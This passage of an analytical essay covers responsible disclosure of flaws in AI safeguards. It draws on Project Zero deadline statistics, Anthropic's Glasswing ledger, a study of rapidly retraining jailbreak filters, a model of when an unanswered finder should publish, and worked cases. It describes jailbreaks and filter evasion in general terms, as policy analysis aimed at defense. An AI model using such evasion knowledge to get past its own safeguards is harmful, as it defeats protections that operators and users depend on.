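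The 2010 study also measured what vendors did after a flaw became public. A deadline is supposed to prompt a fix before then, through the prospect of publication. A vendor that dislikes publicity might hurry to finish the fix before the date, or might wait to see whether the finder will actually publish.

### Project Zero's record

Figures from Google's Project Zero are more directly about deadlines. By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and had published 95 before users could get a patch. Vendors had therefore fixed 95.5% in time, including any extra days the team allowed. According to Security Magazine, the figure was 97.7% in January 2020. Before Project Zero set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months.

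In February 2015, Project Zero began offering vendors up to 14 days beyond its 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from then on, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extra days, leaving 60 unpatched at publication. Vendors that missed day 90 usually finished within the next two weeks, which suggests that the deadline influenced when they finished, although Project Zero gave the extra days only to those that promised a fix within them.

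The team's new policy has no extra days. If vendors kept to the old pattern, about 15% of flaws would become public before a patch even with the full 90 days. The shorter limits will be much harder to meet. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed by November 3. Vendors had closed 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. But they had 90 days at the time, and some could probably have worked faster.

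Project Zero credits deadlines with lasting improvements. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Some of this might have happened anyway, since there was no comparison group of vendors without deadlines. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. To that extent, a deadline changes the order in which a vendor fixes flaws without increasing the number it fixes.

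Project Zero mostly examines products from large companies with security teams, which is a common objection to these figures. The 2026 list includes Apple, Samsung, Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, which can assign more engineers to a repair if they want to. But the list doesn't show large companies doing better. The developers of two free software projects, the Linux kernel and the font library FreeType, closed all nine of their reports within 31 days, while five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. Skilled maintainers who receive a few well-prepared reports can evidently act quickly without a large company behind them.

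### Anthropic's ledger

Many maintainers now receive far more than a few reports. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its Claude models to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's public ledger, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports (about 71%) and patched 629 of the flaws (about 12%).

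Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged if the maintainer has replied, and counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied. At least 3,006 reports had therefore received a reply but no fix. Most of the maintainers did reply, but a finder who gets a reply still can't assume that a fix is close.

Recent reports lower both percentages. A report sent on October 31 counts toward the total even though the maintainer has had only two days to read it. According to figures in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about 2,550 reports had been sent by early September. About half of the reports in the November total were therefore less than two months old, so maintainers still had time to respond to them under Anthropic's 90-day deadline.

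The age of the reports explains only part of the low patch rate. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by early September, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of those older flaws, nearly eight weeks or more after hearing about them.

Some of the reports were also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without having an outside security firm check them, and warns that these may include false positives, which need no patch. In October it started a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

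The number of patches is uncertain. VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger's itemized list, about a third of the total at the top of the page. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck posts, had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger carefully. On the other hand, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, said the company was probably undercounting patches because maintainers do not always announce them.

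A deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws. In the May update, several maintainers said they could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the 680 projects received an average of between seven and eight reports each. At two weeks per report, a maintainer handling them one at a time would need about 15 weeks, longer than the 90-day limit. The number of reports varied widely between projects, however, and minor flaws may take less time to patch.

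Companies that used another Anthropic tool to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference from open-source projects largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Because the companies had found the flaws themselves, they made these repairs without a deadline from an outside finder.

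Anthropic's own deadline was not firm either. In November, it gave maintainers 30 more days on high- and critical-severity reports that had passed day 90 without consequence. It did not say how many reports this covered. The extra 30 days end in mid-December, so the effect of publishing these reports is not yet known.

The ledger is therefore a poor test of what happens when a finder keeps to a deadline. It does show that naming a date is not enough to get a safeguard fixed when the recipients of the reports have too little time and the finder does not publish once the date passes.

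### What a repair can achieve

The companies that run the leading chatbots are more like Apple than a volunteer maintainer. They can pay engineers, and they control the servers their models run on. Whether they can meet a deadline also depends on the kind of safeguard, because what counts as a repair differs for each.

| Safeguard | What the operator can do | What remains broken |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted model | Retrain the filter, often within days or weeks | Techniques the new filter does not recognize |
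| Refusal training in a hosted model | Train and test the model again, which takes longer | Related jailbreaks that the new training missed |
| Refusal training in a downloadable model | Release a corrected version | Copies of the old version that people keep |
| AI-text detector | Change the threshold or advertise a lower accuracy | Either false accusations or missed detections |
| Protective image tool | Release a stronger version | Pictures that someone has already copied |

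A filter on a hosted model is the easiest safeguard to repair, because the operator can replace it without retraining the model. Anthropic had a new filter running on Claude Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government forced the model offline. Few operators will ever have such a strong incentive, so this example of how fast a company can work is weak evidence of its usual speed.

Refusal training takes longer to change because it affects the whole model. A developer who trains a model to refuse more requests about poisons also has to check that it will still help a pharmacist or a worried parent. Including the change in the next model may be more practical, but that model could come out months after a 30-day deadline. In the meantime, the developer can often quickly put a temporary filter in front of the current model.

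The developer of a downloadable model can't recall old copies, but a deadline may still get a corrected version to new users sooner. Businesses that run a copy for their own customers also learn from the deadline when they will need their own filter.

An operator may be unable to make its detector as accurate as advertised, because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The operator could develop a better detector, as some companies have, but that is a research project with no certain end, and it can correct its advertising much sooner. If a finder disproves a company's promise that its detector almost never accuses an honest student, the company can withdraw the promise within a day. Lecturers would then know how little weight to give a score, which may protect students better than a slightly improved detector would.

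### Whether jailbreaks take a long time to fix

If Google is right that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, a 30-day or 90-day deadline makes little sense. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested methods of this kind. They attacked three language models, each protected by a separate filter, with six known types of jailbreak. They assumed the operator had seen just one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example on other harmful topics, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on harmless requests.

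New attacks of the same six types then succeeded 99.6% less often. To simulate attackers who adapt, the researchers also tried altered versions of each type that the filter had not seen, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. Across both sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers retrained the filter without imitations, and about 1.3% succeeded when they used the full number of imitations.

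Any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the researchers also measured how often this one refused harmless requests. Those refusals rose only slightly. The test probably understates the increase a little, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The experiment didn't include the slower parts of a repair at a real company, such as reading the report, testing the new filter and releasing it. It used models from 2024, and later jailbreaks may be harder to learn from a single example. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who know the method might design jailbreaks to get around it.

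Google and its critics may be talking about different repairs. Making a model reliably refuse every dangerous request, however it is phrased, is a long-term, unsolved problem. Peng and colleagues started from that problem, noting that outsiders had broken even some of the best defenses within hours of their release. Their method blocks each new type of jailbreak soon after someone finds it, but leaves the underlying weakness in the model. Google's argument is a good reason not to expect a permanent fix by a set date, but it only weakly supports having no deadline for blocking a reported technique.

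In the experiment, a single working example was enough to train a much better filter. A finder's report can give the operator such an example for free, so an operator that doesn't respond may be missing a fairly cheap repair.

A quick repair is not always enough. Peng and colleagues thought their approach suited misuse in which each failure does little damage or the attacker needs a long series of answers. In those cases, the operator can block the jailbreak before much harm occurs. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, even a repair the next day might come too late. An operator's ability to respond quickly is therefore a good reason to set a deadline, but it doesn't make publishing a dangerous prompt safe when the deadline passes.

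### When a deadline puts pressure on an AI company

No one has published a record like Project Zero's of how long AI developers take to repair safeguards, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Several companies changed their services around the time CERT/CC published the Inception jailbreak. OpenAI had only partly fixed Time Bandit when CERT/CC's 45-day deadline passed. Nobody knows what these companies would have done without a publication deadline.

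The software evidence suggests that a deadline is most likely to work on an operator that has read the report, can make the change alone and has enough staff to do it. The operator also has to believe that the finder will publish. A large company with a flawed filter on its own chatbot can meet all these conditions. If it has stayed silent because it doesn't consider jailbreaks a security problem, a deadline might make it reconsider, since it could expect questions from customers and journalists. Microsoft blocked several requests in its image tool within two days of a critical news story, and a company that expects such a story has a reason to act before it appears.

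A deadline can't get a safeguard fixed if the company never received the report or if nobody knows how to make the repair. For downloaded models, protective image tools and some detectors, waiting longer will not give existing users the protection they were promised, so the deadline mainly determines when they learn that they don't have it.

Before that day, the operator can still tell artists which of their pictures are exposed, advise businesses to add a filter, or stop advertising an accuracy that its detector doesn't have. These steps take much less time than retraining a model, so a finder can reasonably request an earlier date for them than for a technical repair.

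## Choosing the date and the detail of publication

A finder whose report goes unanswered has to choose a publication date without knowing how much harm continued trust in the safeguard does, how much publication would help people misuse the AI, or whether a fix is coming. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a similar problem in software, where a body such as CERT/CC decides how long a flaw stays private and a vendor decides when to release its patch.

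In the model, the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, because it pays for the repair while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks. The body setting the policy therefore shortens the private period to hurry the vendor, and sometimes the patch comes out exactly when the period ends. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that the best deadline is earlier if some users can protect themselves without a patch. However, this ability can increase the total harm, because it leaves the users who lack it worse off. A date that suits a school, which can switch off a faulty image generator, may be too early for a pupil whose photographs are online.

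In this model the vendor knows about the flaw and chooses how fast to work. A finder who has heard nothing doesn't know whether anyone has read the report, so a simpler model is more useful.

### When to stop waiting

Let R be the reliance harm per day that publication would end, V the extra misuse harm from publishing before a fix instead of after one, and h the chance per day that a fix arrives. Waiting one more day adds R in reliance harm but avoids, on average, h × V in misuse harm. The finder should therefore wait as long as h × V is greater than R.

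Waiting is easy to justify when a fix is certain. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno et al., 2023) describes researchers who find a flaw in a product made by a company they believe acts responsibly. The company needs six months to produce a patch, and attackers need three months after publication to develop an attack. If the researchers wait six months, users are safe when the paper comes out. If they publish without telling the company, attackers exploit users for three months. But if the company doesn't respond, the researchers can no longer assume that a patch is coming.

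The following numbers are invented to show how silence changes the date. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the operator is attentive, and an attentive operator has a 3% chance of fixing the flaw each day. An inattentive operator never fixes it. After t days with no fix and no reply, the chance that the operator is attentive is:

0.6e^(−0.03t) ÷ (0.6e^(−0.03t) + 0.4)

The term 0.6e^(−0.03t) is the chance that the operator is attentive but has not finished yet. It shrinks every day, while the 0.4 for an inattentive operator stays the same. After 30 days it is about 0.24, so if there is still no fix, the chance that the operator is attentive is 0.24 ÷ 0.64, or about 38%. After 90 days it is about 9%. The daily chance of a fix, h, is 3% of the chance that the operator is attentive, so it falls from 1.8% at the start to 1.1% on day 30 and 0.3% on day 90.

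| Invented case | R | V | Chance at the start that the operator is attentive | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 100 | 60% | About day 37 |
| More dangerous flaw | 1 | 1,000 | 60% | About day 126 |
| More harm from reliance | 5 | 100 | 60% | At once |
| Operator with a good record | 1 | 100 | 80% | About day 69 |
| Operator with a poor record | 1 | 100 | 40% | About day 10 |

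In the starting case, publishing before a fix does as much harm as 100 days of misplaced trust. Making the flaw ten times as dangerous delays publication by only about 90 days, because a fix is so unlikely by then. When R is 5, the finder should publish at once, even when certain that the operator is attentive, because the benefit of waiting a day is at most 3% of 100, or 3, which is less than R.

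Because the effect of continued silence is predictable, the finder can work out the publication date before sending the report and name it in the first message. If the operator then replies and shows that it is working on a repair, the chance that it is attentive rises to nearly 100%. In the starting case, waiting another day then gains 3 and loses 1, so the finder should allow more time. Policies that give extensions only to vendors making progress follow the same logic.

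### How rediscovery changes the date

V includes only the harm that publication adds, so it is smaller if misusers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Suppose this halves V. In the more dangerous case, the publication date moves from day 126 to about day 101. In the starting case, V falls to 50 and the finder should publish at once.

Silvanovich and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for roughly this reason, though neither gave a rate that a finder could use in the calculation.

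If attackers are already using a flaw, CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" and tells everyone involved to be ready to go public immediately with whatever advice they have. When attackers are already using a jailbreak, that is a strong reason to warn people but a weaker reason to print the prompt, because publication could spread a prompt that a few criminals share privately to thousands of new users.

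### Where the rule fails

The rule compares publishing today with publishing later, but not with never publishing. In the more dangerous case, publishing on day 126 does as much harm as 1,000 more days of reliance on the broken safeguard, so the finder does better to keep the method private for good unless people would otherwise go on using the safeguard for at least that long. In the starting case, publishing on day 37 is worthwhile if the safeguard would otherwise stay in use for at least about 130 more days.

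If V is a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, hardly any plausible R would justify publishing the method. Project Zero makes exceptions to its deadline for "wild-scale user harm that delaying disclosure would help prevent". Under that condition, the harm must be large and waiting must help prevent it. If the operator does not respond, a delay of a few weeks may prevent very little harm, and only permanent secrecy would help.

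R is also usually unknown, even for Glaze. A finder can instead ask how harmful early publication would have to be to justify more waiting. With the invented 60% and 3%, the finder should publish on day 30 if doing so would cause less harm than 88 more days of reliance. By day 90, that threshold is about 364 days. Many finders could say whether early publication is worse than a year of misplaced reliance, even if they couldn't quantify either.

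The assumption of a steady 3% is also doubtful. An operator may be retraining its model without telling the finder and expect to finish on day 80. The real chance of a fix then rises as the finder becomes more pessimistic. The finder should therefore test the safeguard again before publishing, and send the operator a draft, as CERT/CC recommends.

On the other hand, an attentive operator would often reply long before it had a fix, so silence is stronger evidence of inattention than the calculation assumes. If an attentive operator also has a 5% chance of replying each day, the publication date in the starting case moves from day 37 to about day 26, even after allowing for the chance that a late reply would persuade the finder to wait.

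The rule also treats the operator's speed as fixed, but in Arora, Telang and Xu's model a vendor works faster under a shorter deadline. An operator that has read the report may also work faster once it sees a date. This is a reason to announce the date early, though doing so makes no difference if nobody has opened the message.

### Different dates for the warning and the method

The finder can publish a warning and the method on separate dates, instead of the single date assumed so far, because a warning can end most of the reliance harm, while most of the misuse harm comes from the method.

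Suppose that in the starting case a warning alone would end 0.9 of the daily reliance harm and add 5 to the misuse harm, and that publishing the method would end the remaining 0.1 and add 95. Delaying the warning by a day would prevent at most 0.09 of harm and allow 0.9, so the finder should issue it at once. The method should wait until about day 124. Even then, publishing it would do as much harm as 950 days of the remaining reliance harm, so the finder might never publish it. A single deadline on day 37 would delay the warning by more than a month and still release the method nearly three months too early.

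CERT/CC observes that neither immediate, full public disclosure nor complete secrecy is best for society. It asks how much a finder should release, to whom and when, and whether it is acceptable to acknowledge a flaw without giving details. The choices are set out in the table, in which "reviewers" are the journalists, researchers and officials who must decide whether to believe the finder.

| What the finder publishes | What users get | What misusers get | What reviewers can check |
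|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a report exists | The name of a product to watch | An idea of where to look | How long the operator has had the report |
| Hash commitment | Nothing yet | Nothing | Later, that the finder has not changed the report |
| Warning with measured failure rates | A basis for deciding how far to trust the safeguard | Evidence that a weakness exists | The rates, if someone independent can repeat the test |
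| General description | Help in choosing extra protection | A hint, mainly useful to skilled people | Whether the explanation is plausible |
| Full detail | Little more, unless they build their own defenses | A working method | The whole finding |

Project Zero already publishes the most basic kind of notice, which Willis calls an alert and "not a blueprint for attackers". When an operator doesn't respond, such a notice lets the public track how much time has passed. It helps chatbot users less, because they can't do much with the news that someone has reported an unspecified problem.

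### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string. A finder can therefore post a report's hash on the day they send the report, while keeping the report itself private. If the finder later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

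Anthropic does this for the software flaws its models find, and its ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the entry contains only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity ratings after sending the report, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

The hashed document contains the description, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the severity ratings at the time, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). If the outside security firm later changes its rating, readers can see both versions. The document includes only a hash of the attack code, so Anthropic can publish the report without the code and still let someone verify the code later.

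A hash does not prove that a flaw is real, because a dishonest finder could post hashes of ten contradictory reports and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by never removing a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A finder who expects a dispute should post the hash somewhere that records the date independently.

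If a report is very short, someone could also guess its contents by hashing many likely sentences until one matched. Adding a long random string to the report before hashing it prevents this.

A commitment would have helped a little in Shane Jones's dispute with OpenAI over DALL-E 3. A hash posted on December 1, 2023, could later have shown exactly what he had reported that day, though not whether his technique worked.

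### Whether outsiders can check a warning

A warning that gives no method, like Barton-Cooper's about SpaceXAI, is easy to dismiss. False warnings can also do harm, for example by leading lecturers to abandon an accurate detector.

Google's quantum computing researchers faced the same difficulty in March 2026. They had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. They estimated that an attack would need about one-twentieth of the physical qubits (a quantum computer's basic units) that earlier work had suggested. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that unsupported claims of this kind can themselves be an attack, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence.

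The team published its estimates with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that let outsiders confirm that Google had quantum circuits as efficient as it claimed without seeing the circuits. The warning was therefore specific enough for people to plan around, but it did not include instructions.

Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, although the firm had no better quantum method. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited bugs in Google's proof software. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but for two weeks anyone relying on the software could have accepted a false claim as proved.

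The secret also lasted only about two months after Google's announcement. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits with similar resource requirements, having worked out the main ideas from the team's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement and agreed to withhold it, congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) and concluded that the team should publish openly in future.

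Gidney gave three reasons why announcing a secret makes it harder to keep. The announcement attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from it whom to coerce.

His experience is a serious objection to relying on secrecy after a detailed announcement, but it applies less to most jailbreaks. People already assume that chatbots have jailbreaks, so they learn little from hearing that one exists. The announcement matters more if the model had withstood thousands of hours of testing. Someone who finds a jailbreak that gives real help with weapons also faces the risk of coercion, so they could ask a coordinator to issue the warning without naming them.

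A finder probably can't produce a similar proof for a hosted chatbot, because proving how a model behaves would require a copy of the model. Instead, a coordinator can reproduce the jailbreak and say so, as CERT/CC did with Time Bandit. For a detector, the finder can publish a set of human-written essays with the score each one received, so that anyone with access to the product can repeat the test without learning how to evade the detector.

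### Advice for academic researchers

Academics who study attacks on language models mostly do not explain in their papers how they decided when to publish and in how much detail. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology published between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics.

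Some of the researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it in their papers. Many also experimented on models they had trained themselves or on old, freely available ones, where it was unclear whom to tell. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also did not say whether anyone had notified the company.

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper, but they do not derive those numbers from a model. In the invented examples above, that range would be too long for the starting case and too short for the more dangerous flaw, so it is better as a default than as a rule for every flaw.

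One suggestion for freely available models is to make a reasonable effort to alert the provider or the hosting platform. If a small group made the model, the finder can email the researchers who described it in a paper or open an issue on its GitHub or Hugging Face page. These pages are often public, so opening an issue may amount to publication. The first message should ask for a private contact and leave out the method.

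Lent and colleagues advise that if coordination fails, researchers contact other affected parties, then decide whether publication is appropriate and explain their reasoning in the paper. For a jailbreak, those parties might include businesses that have built products on the model. The explanation takes little effort to write and lets readers see how long the operator had and why the paper includes or omits certain details.

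They also favor releasing attack code when appropriate. They argue that attackers will make time to rebuild a method from a paper, but defenders are busy and need the code to test their systems. If the code is too dangerous to release, they want researchers to ask whether to publish the paper at all. That question is useful, but a paper can still be worth publishing without the code, as the Glaze study would have been. With a jailbreak, the prompt is usually the attack code, and only the operator can repair a hosted model, so the argument that releasing the code helps defenders is much weaker.

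### A silent filter vendor

Suppose a vendor sells an image filter to businesses that run image generators, and a finder discovers an easy way past it. The vendor can retrain the filter quickly, so if it is attentive, it might have a 10% chance of fixing the flaw each day. After 30 days without a fix or a reply, the chance that the vendor is attentive falls from 60% to about 7%. With R at 1 and V at 100, the publication date is about day 26. The finder therefore has reason to wait less time for an unresponsive vendor when the flaw could have been fixed quickly.

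The finder could name a publication date 30 days away in the first report, post a hash, and ask a coordinator for help after about two weeks. Businesses that use the filter can add a second one or suspend the generator, so they are the most important to warn. If the finder or coordinator can identify them, a private message before day 30 would reach them without attracting people who want to make abusive images.

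On day 30, the finder can publish the failure rate and a general description. The prompt should stay private as long as it still works. If the finder has signed a confidentiality agreement, publishing even the general description may carry a legal risk.

### A silent detector vendor

A finder who discovers that an essay detector wrongly accuses many second-language writers can publish much sooner. Knowing the false-accusation rate does not help anyone cheat, so V is close to zero. That makes h × V close to zero however likely a fix is, so any real reliance harm is enough to justify publishing.

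A few days' notice is still sensible. The vendor may see that the finder tested an old version or used the wrong threshold, which would be harder to correct after publication. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can publish the product's name, the version, the test essays and the error rate for each group of writers. The writers should have agreed to have their essays published.

If the same detector also misses some machine-written essays, the finder should keep the details of those misses private even if the vendor never replies.

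### A silent model developer

Some jailbreaks are harmless enough to publish in full on an ordinary deadline, even if the developer does not respond, because V is close to zero.

A universal jailbreak that gives real help with chemical weapons needs different treatment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so the finder should try contacting a coordinator early and tell other developers whose models have the same flaw.

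The calculation gives little guidance on when to publish such a prompt. If an attentive developer had a 1% chance of fixing the flaw each day because it had to retrain the model, the publication date would be about day 260 with R at 1 and V at 1,000. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The finder would also have to believe that people would otherwise go on relying on the broken safeguard for several more years. V could also be far higher than 1,000.

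A public warning can come much earlier. After 30 days, say, the finder or coordinator could name the developer and the general kind of harm, give the dates of the messages, and report whether anyone had independently reproduced the jailbreak. They would keep the prompt private, even if the developer never replied. Businesses using the model could use the warning to add their own filters, and journalists and regulators could ask the developer why it had not replied.
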